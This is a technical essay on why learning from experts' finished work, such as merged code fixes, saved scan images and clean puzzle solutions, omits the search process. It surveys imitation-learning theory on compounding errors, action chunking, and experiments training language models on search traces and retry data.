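# Learning from experts' finished work instead of the process behind it

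## What finished work records and what it leaves out

Much of what AI systems learn from is finished work, such as published text, worked solutions, merged code, and the scan images a clinician saved to a patient's file. An expert produced each of these by looking, trying, failing and undoing, and kept what remained at the end. What the expert kept is the end product, and everything the expert did to reach it is the search process.

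A model that learned from finished work may still have to work in the middle of a job. Coding agents, which are language models that open files, edit them and run tests on their own, do this constantly, and so would a program that guides a clinician's hand during a scan. Such models meet dead ends, poor views, missing facts and their own mistakes. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, connect some of the planning failures of language models to training text that shows the outcomes of decisions but seldom how anyone reached them. The evidence is mixed on how far this criticism holds and for which kinds of work.

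### A bug fix from report to merge

In the laboratory study *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) gave ten experienced Java programmers an unfamiliar drawing program of nine files and about 500 lines. The programmers had 70 minutes to deal with five user complaints and requests, one of them about scrolling. Eight of the nine who worked on the scrolling bug began by resizing the window and saw that the drawing area filled in only partly. So they searched the code for a method with "paint" in its name, and each time found paintComponent(), which was not responsible for the bug.

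Suppose a developer on a public project makes the same mistake at first but finishes the job. She changes paintComponent() so that it redraws the whole area, runs the program, and the blank strip is still there. She writes a test that enlarges the window and checks the result. The test fails, so it at least reproduces the fault. She undoes her edit. She searches again and goes through two more files before reaching the code that sets up the window, where the drawing area never reports its new size. She changes two lines and the test passes. She then submits a pull request, a proposed code change that other project members review before merging. A reviewer approves the fix, and the project merges it.

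Everything after the wrong turn is invented, but none of it is unusual. In the laboratory, 88% of the developers' searches led to nothing they used later in the task, and they spent about 36% of their time on irrelevant code. Those figures are probably higher than they would be for people who know their own project, since the ten were all students working on unfamiliar code without comments. But experienced developers also need repeated attempts. *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2021) analysed 28 hours of live-streamed work by 11 professionals and found that they edited and ran the program seven times, on average, before fixing a defect. Many defects took a single cycle, and some took far more than seven. Coding agents undo their work as well. In one run traced in detail in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and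 colleagues, 2026), the agent deliberately reverted a change. The revert exposed a second bug, which the agent then fixed.

The merged diff, meaning the line-by-line difference between the old code and the new, consists of two changed lines and a test. The project also keeps the bug report, the developer's description of the change and any review comments. These records leave out her visit to paintComponent(), the theory that led her there, the edit that did nothing, and the files she opened and closed again. They include the test only in the form that passes. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) gives a similar list for work that people do with coding agents: the final diff usually omits why the contributor changed their mind, which alternatives failed, and which assumptions were still uncertain at the end.

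Some of the steps that finished work leaves out are clutter, but two studies suggest that others carry useful information. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) had 20 developers debug with different kinds of help. Showing them where the fault lay did not make them more successful, while offering them candidate explanations made them six times more likely to succeed. A diff shows the location precisely but hardly ever includes the explanations that were rejected. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers the complete log of how a coding agent had produced a change, and the share of known problems that the reviewers caught rose from 23.03% to 25.87%. This gain was modest and appeared in only four of six set-ups. More selective ways of presenting or consulting the same log raised the share by 4.05 to 7.32 percentage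 points, so the log held useful information that the diff lacked, along with a good deal of noise.

The public record is sometimes fuller than in the drawing example. Luo and colleagues reconstruct a pull request to Alamofire, a networking library for Apple's Swift language, in which both the first attempt and the merged version survive. The first attempt contained a condition meant to stop the code from loading an Apple framework on systems without it. The condition excluded 32-bit iOS but not Linux or Windows. A reviewer objected, and the merged version excludes all three. Corrections like this are common in work by agents. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 45.1% of the merged pull requests that agents had written needed revisions from reviewers. But this kind of history begins when the author submits the change, so it leaves out any mistakes the author fixed before then.

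An ultrasound scan leaves even less of a record. The sonographer slides and tilts the probe, loses sight of the organ behind a rib or a pocket of gas, presses harder, and asks the patient to turn until a clear cross-section appears. Then she freezes the image, takes measurements and saves it. A long examination produces a handful of still images and a written report. Most of the frames are lost, including the bad ones she used to work out which way to move the probe.

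### States, actions and what training does with them

Imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by copying an expert, has terms for describing this process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines them for robots and virtual characters, but they also fit the bug fix. A state is the situation in which the developer must choose what to do next, which here consists of the current code and the output of the last test. An action is what she does in that state, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the program. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. The developer's policy is unknown, and an observer can only watch what she does. For an AI system, the policy is the trained model. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states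 and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, together with what the developer observed after each action. For the drawing bug, it would include the useless edit and the step that undid it.

Neither the developer nor an agent sees the full state, because most of the code is unread. Each has only the bug report and the history of actions and results so far. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training data for coding agents, defines the agent's input this way. If an observation is missing from that history, the sensible next action changes. For example, opening the window code is an odd first move but an obvious one after paintComponent() has been ruled out as the cause of the bug.

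Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from an expert. The trainer breaks the recorded trajectories into M pairs of state and action, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this average as small as possible:

(1/M) · Σ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ)), summed over j = 1, …, M

Here f(s, θ) is the model's output in state s, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the expert's action. The sum includes only states in the record, so training doesn't directly affect what the model does in other states.

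Learning from merged code leaves out more of the process than cloning a trajectory does. The record of the developer's hour of work contains only the code before the fix and the code after it. A model that learns to turn the old code into the new treats the entire fix as one action taken in the starting state, with no intermediate states to learn from, good or bad.

Language models are trained in several stages that use data differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous and varied body of text. Most finished work enters training at this stage. Code has traditionally appeared there as separate files, and Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) note in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a report from NVIDIA, that pretraining text usually contains almost no examples of agents at work. Some developers therefore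 add a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on chosen material, such as whole code repositories and pull requests.

Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want. If the examples are trajectories, fine-tuning is behaviour cloning. Singhal and colleagues apply the penalty only to the agent's own messages and commands, not to the file contents and test results it received, because the model should respond to those and not learn to produce them. If the examples are questions with final answers, the model practises only the last step. Trajectories by human experts are expensive, so most come from other models, and developers tend to filter them. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) cites two training pipelines, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, that use test results to select successful runs.

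Reinforcement learning needs no expert record of the steps. The model attempts a task, a scorer such as a test suite returns a reward, and training makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. Because the data come from the model's own attempts, including dead ends, reinforcement learning is an obvious possible remedy for what finished work leaves out. But the model needs an environment to practise in, and *daVinci-Dev* notes that engineers can turn only a limited number of public repositories into environments where the code runs, partly because many have unclear instructions.

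### The argument and where it can break

The case against relying on end products rests on four premises.

1. The record keeps a selected part of what the expert met.
2. A model that acts during the work meets the unselected part.
3. Training on the selected part does not settle what the model does elsewhere.
4. Nothing else in the model's training supplies what is missing.

If all four hold, we have good reason to expect a model to do worse in the middle of a job than its performance on finished work suggests. But the argument depends on all four, and any of them could be false.

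Selection stops being a problem when somebody stores the process. This is easy with agents, because their software can log each message, command and result. Records of the search process therefore exist for much of the work that agents now do, though it is unclear whether anyone trains on them. Most work by people has no such record. Even for agents, complete public records have been scarce, and in 2025 *On the Use of Agentic Coding* was still calling for datasets that run from the first prompt to the decision to merge.

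Whether a model encounters what finished work leaves out depends on its job. A program that classifies saved images after a scan works with the same kind of image it was trained on. Agents may also solve easy tasks fairly directly. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon's cloud division, analysed about 154,000 agent runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the patch in a single edit on 70% and 77% of runs, respectively. The researchers also measured backtracking, defined as the share of a known correct fix that an agent had reproduced and then lost. Averaged over runs, it peaked at 0.014 for Opus and 0.047 for Gemini on a scale from 0 to 1, though the two models solved the same proportion of problems.

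Those numbers are small, which is evidence against the idea that agents flounder through every task. They tell us less about dead ends than they might seem to, because the measure registers only progress that the agent made and then lost. If an agent edits the wrong file and later undoes the edit, it has lost none of the correct fix, so the measure doesn't change. Time spent reading irrelevant code doesn't change it either.

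Training on an expert's recorded actions doesn't settle what a model will do elsewhere, because two policies can agree with the expert in every recorded state and do opposite things in all the others. A trained network does generalise from what it has seen, and it may do so well. This is easier to measure when the model has no other source of knowledge, so Gandhi and colleagues' experiment is useful here: they trained small models from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle. A model trained only on optimal solutions solved 25.73% of new problems, while one trained on written-out searches, including their dead ends, solved 51.27%. It is harder to know what this implies for a large model already trained on a good part of the internet.

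Large models also train on unpolished material, including bug reports and forum threads in which people describe what went wrong. Developers also deliberately add what finished work leaves out. Singhal and colleagues added build logs, because pull requests don't record how the environment responded, and over a million agent trajectories, to teach skills such as testing a change and recovering from a failure. They then compared three versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, all with the same fine-tuning at the end. The version without mid-training solved 59.7%. Mid-training on natural software records alone raised this to 60.5%, and adding the trajectories raised it to 63.5%, so most of the gain came from the trajectories. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on end products, because the natural records already included logs and commit histories and the fine-tuning was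 itself geared to agents. But it does show that the last premise is false of at least one current training recipe.

### Four omissions and one excess

The simplest omission is a state that the expert never visited. A developer who knows the drawing program goes straight to the window code and never sees the error that a clumsy change to paintComponent() would have caused, so even a complete recording of her work would not contain it. A model that causes that error has no example to follow, and one mistake can make the next more likely.

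Unlike states that nobody reached, failed steps did happen but were left out of the finished work. Examples are the undone edit and the first run of the test, with the message it printed. The distinction matters in practice because a fuller recording would recover the failed steps.

Finished work often leaves out poor views, such as a blurred frame, a slice at the wrong angle, or a file that turned out not to matter. These are easy to overlook because they aren't mistakes. But a sonographer who gets a poor image has to recognise that it is inadequate and decide how to move the probe, and a collection of saved images records neither judgement. A model trained on that collection may never have been given an image where the right response is to keep looking.

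Finished work can also leave out how often attempts fail, even when it includes some failures. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, of which projects merged 71.48%. The merged requests mostly had close to zero failed automatic checks, while many of the others had several. *daVinci-Dev* and Singhal and colleagues both build their pull-request data from merged changes only. Applying that rule to these agents would remove about 9,600 attempts and leave a sample in which every proposal was accepted and the checks nearly always passed. A model could learn from that sample what good code looks like, but not how often its own code is likely to be wrong. The 71.48% merge rate doesn't show how often a first attempt works either, because an agent may have failed many times before submitting anything, and projects can reject working code for other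 reasons.

Finished work also contains hindsight information, meaning facts that were unknown when someone had to decide. The training examples in *daVinci-Dev* present the relevant files first and the edits afterwards, to imitate a developer who looks and then acts. The pipeline finds those files by checking which ones the finished diff changed, but nobody has that list at the start of a job. When Ko and colleagues gave their programmers a different bug in the drawing program, half of them looked first in the file for the pencil tool, but the fault was in a file with the uninformative name PaintWindow. A training example that opens with the right file leaves out this search and gives only its result.

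### Problems that look similar

Finished work can leave out the expert's process even when the records are accurate. A merged fix can be correct, and a saved image can show exactly what its report describes. Checking the records for errors may be useful for other reasons, but it wouldn't recover the missing process.

The gap between a search process and its end product is also separate from differences between hospitals or projects. A model may do badly in a new hospital because the machines and patients there are unlike those it learned from. But even with one patient on one machine, the sonographer saves only some of the frames that cross the screen. Collecting saved images from fifty more hospitals would help the model handle new machines and patients, but it might do nothing about the unsaved frames.

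Process supervision is the easiest term to confuse with the subject here, because of its name. It means feedback on steps. As Gandhi and colleagues describe it, developers train a separate model to score each intermediate step of a solution, then train the language model on those scores. In mathematics this worked better than scoring final answers alone, but it required a very large set of human judgements on individual steps. Data about steps, by contrast, is a record of what somebody did and saw, whether or not anyone graded it. A team could store ten thousand complete trajectories without scoring any of them, or pay people to grade every line of tidy solutions with no backtracking.

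## Situations the expert never reached

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network took in a coarse image of the road and produced a steering direction. Its first version learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real images while a person drove, but he warned in *ALVINN* that the network would need examples of getting back to the centre of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

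A good driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the images used to train the network never show the van out of position, as Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. But the network will sometimes stray when it drives by itself. Pomerleau used software to create the missing views, shifting each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres. The software moved nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right.

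Each shifted image then needed a steering direction, which the driver had never given. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau calculated it for a version that also rotated the images by up to 6 degrees. The correct direction was the one that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. After about five minutes of training while a person drove at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it hadn't been trained on. Neither paper compares this with training on unshifted images, so it is hard to tell how much the artificial views contributed.

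The method depends on geometry. Pomerleau knew where the camera sat relative to the ground, so he could use a short calculation to work out what a sensible driver would do if the car were a metre further left. No comparably simple formula exists for what a developer would do after a clumsy edit to an unfamiliar file, or for how a sonographer would move the probe after losing view of the organ.

The van illustrates covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Covariate shift also arises when a hospital buys a new scanner, but in imitation learning the model itself causes the shift, because each steering decision determines the next camera image. The expert's policy π* reaches a distribution of states d(π*), and the learned policy π reaches a distribution d(π). Behaviour cloning trains the model to make few errors on d(π*), but the model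 then runs on d(π). The two distributions match only if the model behaves like the expert.

More demonstrations may not prepare a model for situations the expert never reached. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a model that learned to steer a car in a video game from a person's screen images and steering angles. Its errors on held-out examples were close to its errors on the training examples, so it was not simply memorising. It still left the road three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra demonstration data fixed this. When the teacher instead supplied corrections for situations the model itself had reached, failures fell to nearly zero with the same number of examples.

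### From one wrong action to a lost run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Consider a task of T steps, where each step costs something between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of following policy π. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the average probability, over the T steps, that it chooses a different action from the expert. Their bound is

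J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Suppose the learner and the expert start in the same state, and chance events fall the same way for both. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay on the same path and incur the same costs. Let εₜ be the learner's error rate at step t of the expert's path, with the rates over all T steps adding up to Tε. The probability that the learner has left the path by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, and so at most Tε. After it leaves, low error on the expert's states guarantees nothing, and the worst case is an extra cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost of any single step is therefore at most Tε, and the total over T steps is at most T²ε.

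If errors are independent, a learner with a 1% error rate has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of completing a 100-step task without a mistake. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be Tε, or 1. The quadratic bound is 100² × 0.01, or 100, which equals the loss from getting every step wrong.

A 1% error rate can lead to the maximum possible loss. A learner that always gets the first of 100 actions wrong, but agrees with the expert in every later state on the expert's path, has an error rate ε of 1%. If that first mistake is irreversible and every state after it is bad, the learner incurs the full loss of 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that nobody can improve the bound in general, because the loss reaches it on some problems. They also cite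 a milder case from sequence prediction, where the model must predict each output from the one before. With the same numbers, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100, compared with the 1 expected from the error rate alone.

How long a mistake's effects last matters more than how many steps the task has. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. Where an expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small, and the extra cost is at most uTε. But this better bound holds only if ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and expert demonstrations alone don't provide that. Bagnell similarly suggests reading T as an effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which a mistake can still do harm.

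On this reading, a coding agent is better placed than a car to recover from mistakes, because version control lets it undo almost any edit and a failing test may expose an error within a few steps. But the agent still has to choose to undo the edit, in a state that the finished fix doesn't include.

### When longer tasks need not be harder

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound led many researchers to think that cloning recorded behaviour was inherently worse than letting the learner act and ask the expert for corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this conclusion was too strong. They found that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the length of the task, H, under the following assumptions.

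1. The learner has n complete trajectories from independent runs of the expert, with the state and the expert's action at every step.
2. The set Π of policies that the learner can choose from contains the expert's own policy. This condition is called realizability. In the basic theorem Π is also finite.
3. The learner picks the policy with the lowest logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over every recorded action a in its state s.
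4. The total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, and R does not grow with H.
5. The complexity of the policy set, log|Π|, does not grow with H either. This is typical when the same parameters choose the action at every step.
6. The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step.

Writing J for expected reward this time, and π̂ for the learned policy, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

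J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The formula does not include H, the number of steps in each trajectory. Suppose the total reward is at most 1, the learner chooses among a million policies, and we want 95% confidence of coming within 0.1 of the expert. By the formula, the learner then needs about 1,400 trajectories, whether each has a hundred steps or ten thousand. This number is only an illustration, because real networks don't come in finite sets.

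The theorem is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. Their bound starts from an average error per step, which implies only that the learner's chance of ever leaving the expert's path is at most Tε. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. The learner and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's. Error on the expert's data, if measured over whole trajectories, therefore reflects the learner's chance of ever leaving the expert's path. Minimising logarithmic loss keeps that chance low, at a rate that depends on n and the complexity of Π. A learner that does leave the path can lose at most R, however long the run.

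Relaxing these conditions makes the bound depend on the horizon again. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. If the learner also needs separate parameters for each step, the growth is quadratic again. If the expert is stochastic, meaning they may act differently in the same state, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, and when R equals H the number of trajectories needed can grow with the square of the horizon.

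Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction. They trained experts by reinforcement learning on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beam Rider, cloned them, and varied the length of the runs while keeping the reward scale fixed. The gap between clone and expert did not grow as the runs got longer, and in Beam Rider it shrank slightly. Length also made little difference in simplified text-generation experiments, though the researchers describe these results as more nuanced.

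I expect realizability to be the condition least likely to hold in practice. An expert produced by reinforcement learning is itself a trained policy, so a similar network can probably represent it. It is much less clear that a network can represent the policy of a human driver or developer. Bagnell considers the assumption "generally far too strict", and Foster and colleagues caution that their comparison may not account for imperfect model classes. Their theory extends to such classes, but they leave a thorough study to later work.

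The learner in Bagnell's driving game used linear regression to predict a steering angle. The theorem assumes logarithmic loss and a set of policies known to contain the expert's, so the learner's failures don't contradict it. They do suggest that the theorem's conditions exclude some ordinary applications. Steering angles also vary continuously, which raises a further problem.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

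A model choosing among a few buttons can match an expert's choice exactly, but one predicting a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. Foster and colleagues' argument relies on counting exact matches, so it doesn't apply to continuous actions like steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this is not just a limitation of that proof, because errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous.

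The result is striking because the problem looks well behaved. The expert is deterministic and smooth; roughly, small changes in the state lead to small changes in the action. The environment is also smooth, and it is exponentially stable, so the effect of a nudge dies away quickly, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Yet in some problems of this kind, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from the expert's data does exponentially worse when it runs than you would expect from its error on that data. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the policy's actions doesn't help, and neither does learning from the same recordings in another way.

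The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other. The learner can't determine from the demonstrations which world it is in. Both worlds are stable without intervention, so the learner could keep either one stable by doing nothing, but it would then imitate the expert poorly. A smooth policy that imitates well on the recorded states has to react to small deviations in some particular way, and any such reaction destabilises one of the two worlds. In that world, each reaction enlarges the error that caused it. An error that grows by 10% a step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

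Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, and a standard cloned policy drifted badly. Random actions and no action were both worse than the learned policies at first, but their errors didn't build up, and over the whole run they did better than every learned policy. So a policy can closely match the expert in states the expert visited and still do worse overall than taking no action.

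The theorem is about worst cases, and there are several ways to avoid them. One is to use a less simple policy, which may react abruptly to small changes, use the history as well as the current state, or add randomness whose form depends on the state. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, have this last property, and in the simulation they drifted less than the standard clone. Another is to collect better data. If the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough around the usual path, and the expert's control keeps the system stable, plain behaviour cloning works with only limited compounding of errors. Knowing the environment's dynamics would also help, at least in principle. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the environment is unstable when left alone, no algorithm can avoid exponential error growth in every case using only ordinary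 expert demonstrations.

For unstable environments, then, the data have to change. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that it is enough to add random noise to some of the executed actions while the expert performs the task. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recording includes the expert's response. The proof still requires the expert's own control to be stable, so that the expert can recover from such pushes. In simulations of a running robot, large enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, and in simulations of a humanoid it was more reliable.

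Pomerleau did something similar with shifted images, but he calculated the corrections, whereas Zhang and colleagues have the expert demonstrate them. Both methods add training examples of states just off the expert's path, each paired with a suitable action.

### Predicting several actions at once

Most current robot policies use another of these remedies, action chunking, though usually for other reasons. The model takes one observation and predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the next observation. Chunking usually raises success rates considerably, even though ignoring what happens between observations should make a robot clumsier. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from reducing compounding error.

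Zhang and colleagues argue that stability explains much of why chunking helps. In a stable environment, small deviations shrink on their own unless the policy reacts to them badly. A flawed policy that reacts at every step can amplify its own errors, while a long enough chunk gives those errors time to shrink. They prove that such chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable environments. Many robot arms meet this condition because they accept target positions and use a fast low-level controller to reach them, which makes the system stable.

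Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the explanations separately. Their most informative comparison used a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. Such a policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so if it performs as well as chunking, chunking's benefit can't come from making fewer decisions. They also tried picking the delay at random at each step. The table gives success rates on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on three harder tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic.

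| Tasks | One action per look | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90 the delayed policy did better than chunking, which is surprising because it acts on old information. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that errors build up over a run, so an earlier observation tends to look more like the expert's data than the current one does. They prove that, in smooth deterministic environments, an ordinary policy's error can grow like 2ᴴ, while a delay or chunk of k steps reduces the worst case to about (k + 1)ᴴᐟᵏ. When actions are target positions, the error grows only quadratically, and the delay divides it by roughly k.

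The second reason, unrelated to compounding, is that people pause. In one task the demonstrators reached a drawer handle, stopped for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a model that uses only the current observation has no basis for choosing between waiting and pulling. An observation from before the pause shows how far along the demonstrator was. On the harder Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay performed much worse than chunking, and random delays closed most of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues take this as evidence that a chunking model also gains from combining many slightly different predictors, as an ensemble does.

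Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put much more weight on pauses and similar habits. They wrote two programs to demonstrate a simulated furniture task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it in. One program chose its actions from the current and previous states only. The other also had hidden plans, waited for varying numbers of steps, and sometimes repeated its alignment movements. The learned policies took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before getting new frames. Policies trained on the first program did best when they carried out one action at a time. Those trained on the second program, or on a person's demonstrations, did best with an intermediate number. On three other tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations and on history-free ones differed in the same way.

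Zeng and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations on the furniture task. With only 100, even the policy trained on the simpler program did best with chunks of four actions. They attribute this to compounding error, since 100 demonstrations cover few of the states the robot strays into. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best chunk length shifted only slightly. Three rounds of expert corrections, each adding 40 demonstrations, also changed it little. They conclude that compounding error mattered mainly when data were scarce, and that the demonstrators' reliance on history mattered more.

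That conclusion is limited because the experiment measured which chunk length worked best, not how many failures came from compounding error. More data or corrections can raise the success rate at every chunk length without changing which is best. The threshold between 100 and 200 demonstrations also comes from one simulated task with one scripted expert. Still, it may help reconcile the two 2026 papers, since Libero-90 has 50 demonstrations per task, which is in the range where Zeng and colleagues would expect compounding error to matter.

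If short memory is the main problem, a longer memory should remove the need for chunks, and it largely did. With 1,000 demonstrations from the second program, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded on 93.2% of attempts. The best policy with two frames needed chunks of six actions and reached 90.6%. The difference is small, but two physical tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, showed the same pattern. When the policies saw eight frames instead of two, the best chunk length fell from eight actions to two and success rates rose, although each figure comes from only 20 trials.

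### What these theorems require of the record

All this work starts from a much fuller record than a finished product. Robot demonstrations contain the expert's action at every step, and Ross and Bagnell's error rate and Foster and colleagues' n trajectories both depend on having those actions. The merged fix to the drawing program doesn't show which file the developer opened next, so nobody can calculate how often a model would choose differently. The more encouraging theorems are therefore not evidence that finished work is enough to learn from. The discouraging ones don't strictly apply either, but they describe learners with more information, so they give little reason for optimism.

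One way to apply Foster and colleagues' result to finished text is to treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A merged diff is then a complete trajectory, and language models use the same training procedure, minimising logarithmic loss on the next token. But the expert who follows that trajectory is fictional. She reads the bug report and types the correct fix from beginning to end, without opening a file or running a test. Even if every condition held, the guarantee would cover only imitating her in the situations she meets, and not what to do after a failed test.

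Realizability also becomes more demanding, because some setting of the model's parameters would have to do what the fictional expert does and the real developer could not. This is plausible when the fix follows directly from the bug report and the surrounding code, but when it depended on something the developer learned by running the program, the model would have to guess.

Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential result does not carry over to coding agents, because tokens and shell commands are discrete actions. Reverting a change can also keep the effective horizon short. An ultrasound probe moves continuously, so a program that learned to guide one by imitation would face the harder problem. Chunking, delays and added noise would all require recordings of how sonographers move the probe, which saved images don't provide.

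## Mistakes and corrections missing from final answers

A worked solution leaves out the steps that its writer tried and abandoned. Researchers have tested, mostly on puzzles, whether training language models on these steps helps. They use puzzles because a program can generate both the failed attempts and the clean solution, and can check any answer. The main question is whether a model trained only on clean solutions can learn to search for one.

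### One puzzle written two ways

In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. Gandhi and colleagues print one puzzle in both forms. The numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. The clean solution has three lines:

74 + 24 = 98
36 + 44 = 80
98 − 80 = 18

A search trace is a written record of a search, including its failed branches. The trace for this puzzle begins with five possible first moves. One is 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30. The search program follows that branch and lists five ways to continue, including 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12. It then drops the branch and expands the other four first moves in the same way. It returns to the numbers 30 and 12 only after 30 operations, then subtracts them to reach 18.

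The program searched inefficiently. It wrote down the pairs 54 and 36, and 38 and 20, each one subtraction away from 18, but moved on because it was working level by level. Still, the trace shows the program switching five times from one set of numbers to another it had found earlier, while the clean solution shows no switches. A model trained only on clean solutions may learn which sums tend to work, but it gets no example of what to do when they don't.

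Gandhi and colleagues ran 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 puzzles. The searches reached the target about 57% of the time, so their traces contained roughly 285,000 correct answers. They then trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch for the same number of steps, one on the traces and one on a correct, direct solution to every puzzle. The model trained on traces solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on direct solutions, even though the second model had seen 75% more correct answers.

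The trace model did not closely copy any one strategy, and it did slightly worse than the strategies did on average. The strategies had exact arithmetic, while the model had to do its own and made about two errors per trace. Further training on its own successes raised the share of puzzles it solved by about 5 percentage points. After such training, models solved about 36% of a sample of puzzles on which the original searches had failed, and about 4% of a sample that none of the strategies could solve.

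The trace model has an advantage in this comparison because it can write thousands of tokens and try dozens of combinations, while the clean-solution model writes three operations and stops. If the clean-solution model had an independent 25.73% chance of solving each puzzle at every attempt, three attempts would solve 59% of puzzles, more than the trace model solved. The true figure would be lower because real puzzles vary in difficulty, but the experiment still can't separate the effect of learning to search from the effect of having more tries.

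### Errors followed by corrections

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a much smaller addition to the clean record. They used computer-generated word problems in which each quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a school, depends on others. A solution works out one quantity per sentence, with all arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the sums easy. The model's most common mistake is to begin a sentence about a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. Once it has written "Define Central High's Film Studio as", it can't erase the words.

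The researchers created "retry data", in which errors are followed immediately by corrections. Before each correct sentence, a program inserted a false start with probability p. After each false start, it added a marker for going back and drew again with the same probability. With p = 0.5, this averages one false start per sentence. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those given retry data saw fewer problems.

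Models trained on data with errors still did better on problems longer than those in training. When training problems had up to 15 operations and test problems had 23, accuracy was about 78% after error-free training and about 94% after training with p = 0.5. When training went up to 21 operations and the test to 32, accuracy rose from about 85% to 94%. On problems no longer than those in training, the error-free models already scored above 99%, which left little room for improvement.

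Models trained on many errors still mostly wrote correct sentences, because a correct sentence was the most likely continuation at any given step. With p = 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. Excluding the false starts from the training penalty made little difference.

Ye and colleagues tried making a model trained without errors retry when it made a mistake. A small classifier reading the model's internal state could detect, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity was ready to be computed. Whenever the classifier detected an error, the software deleted the sentence and had the model generate another, up to ten times per solution. On the 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%.

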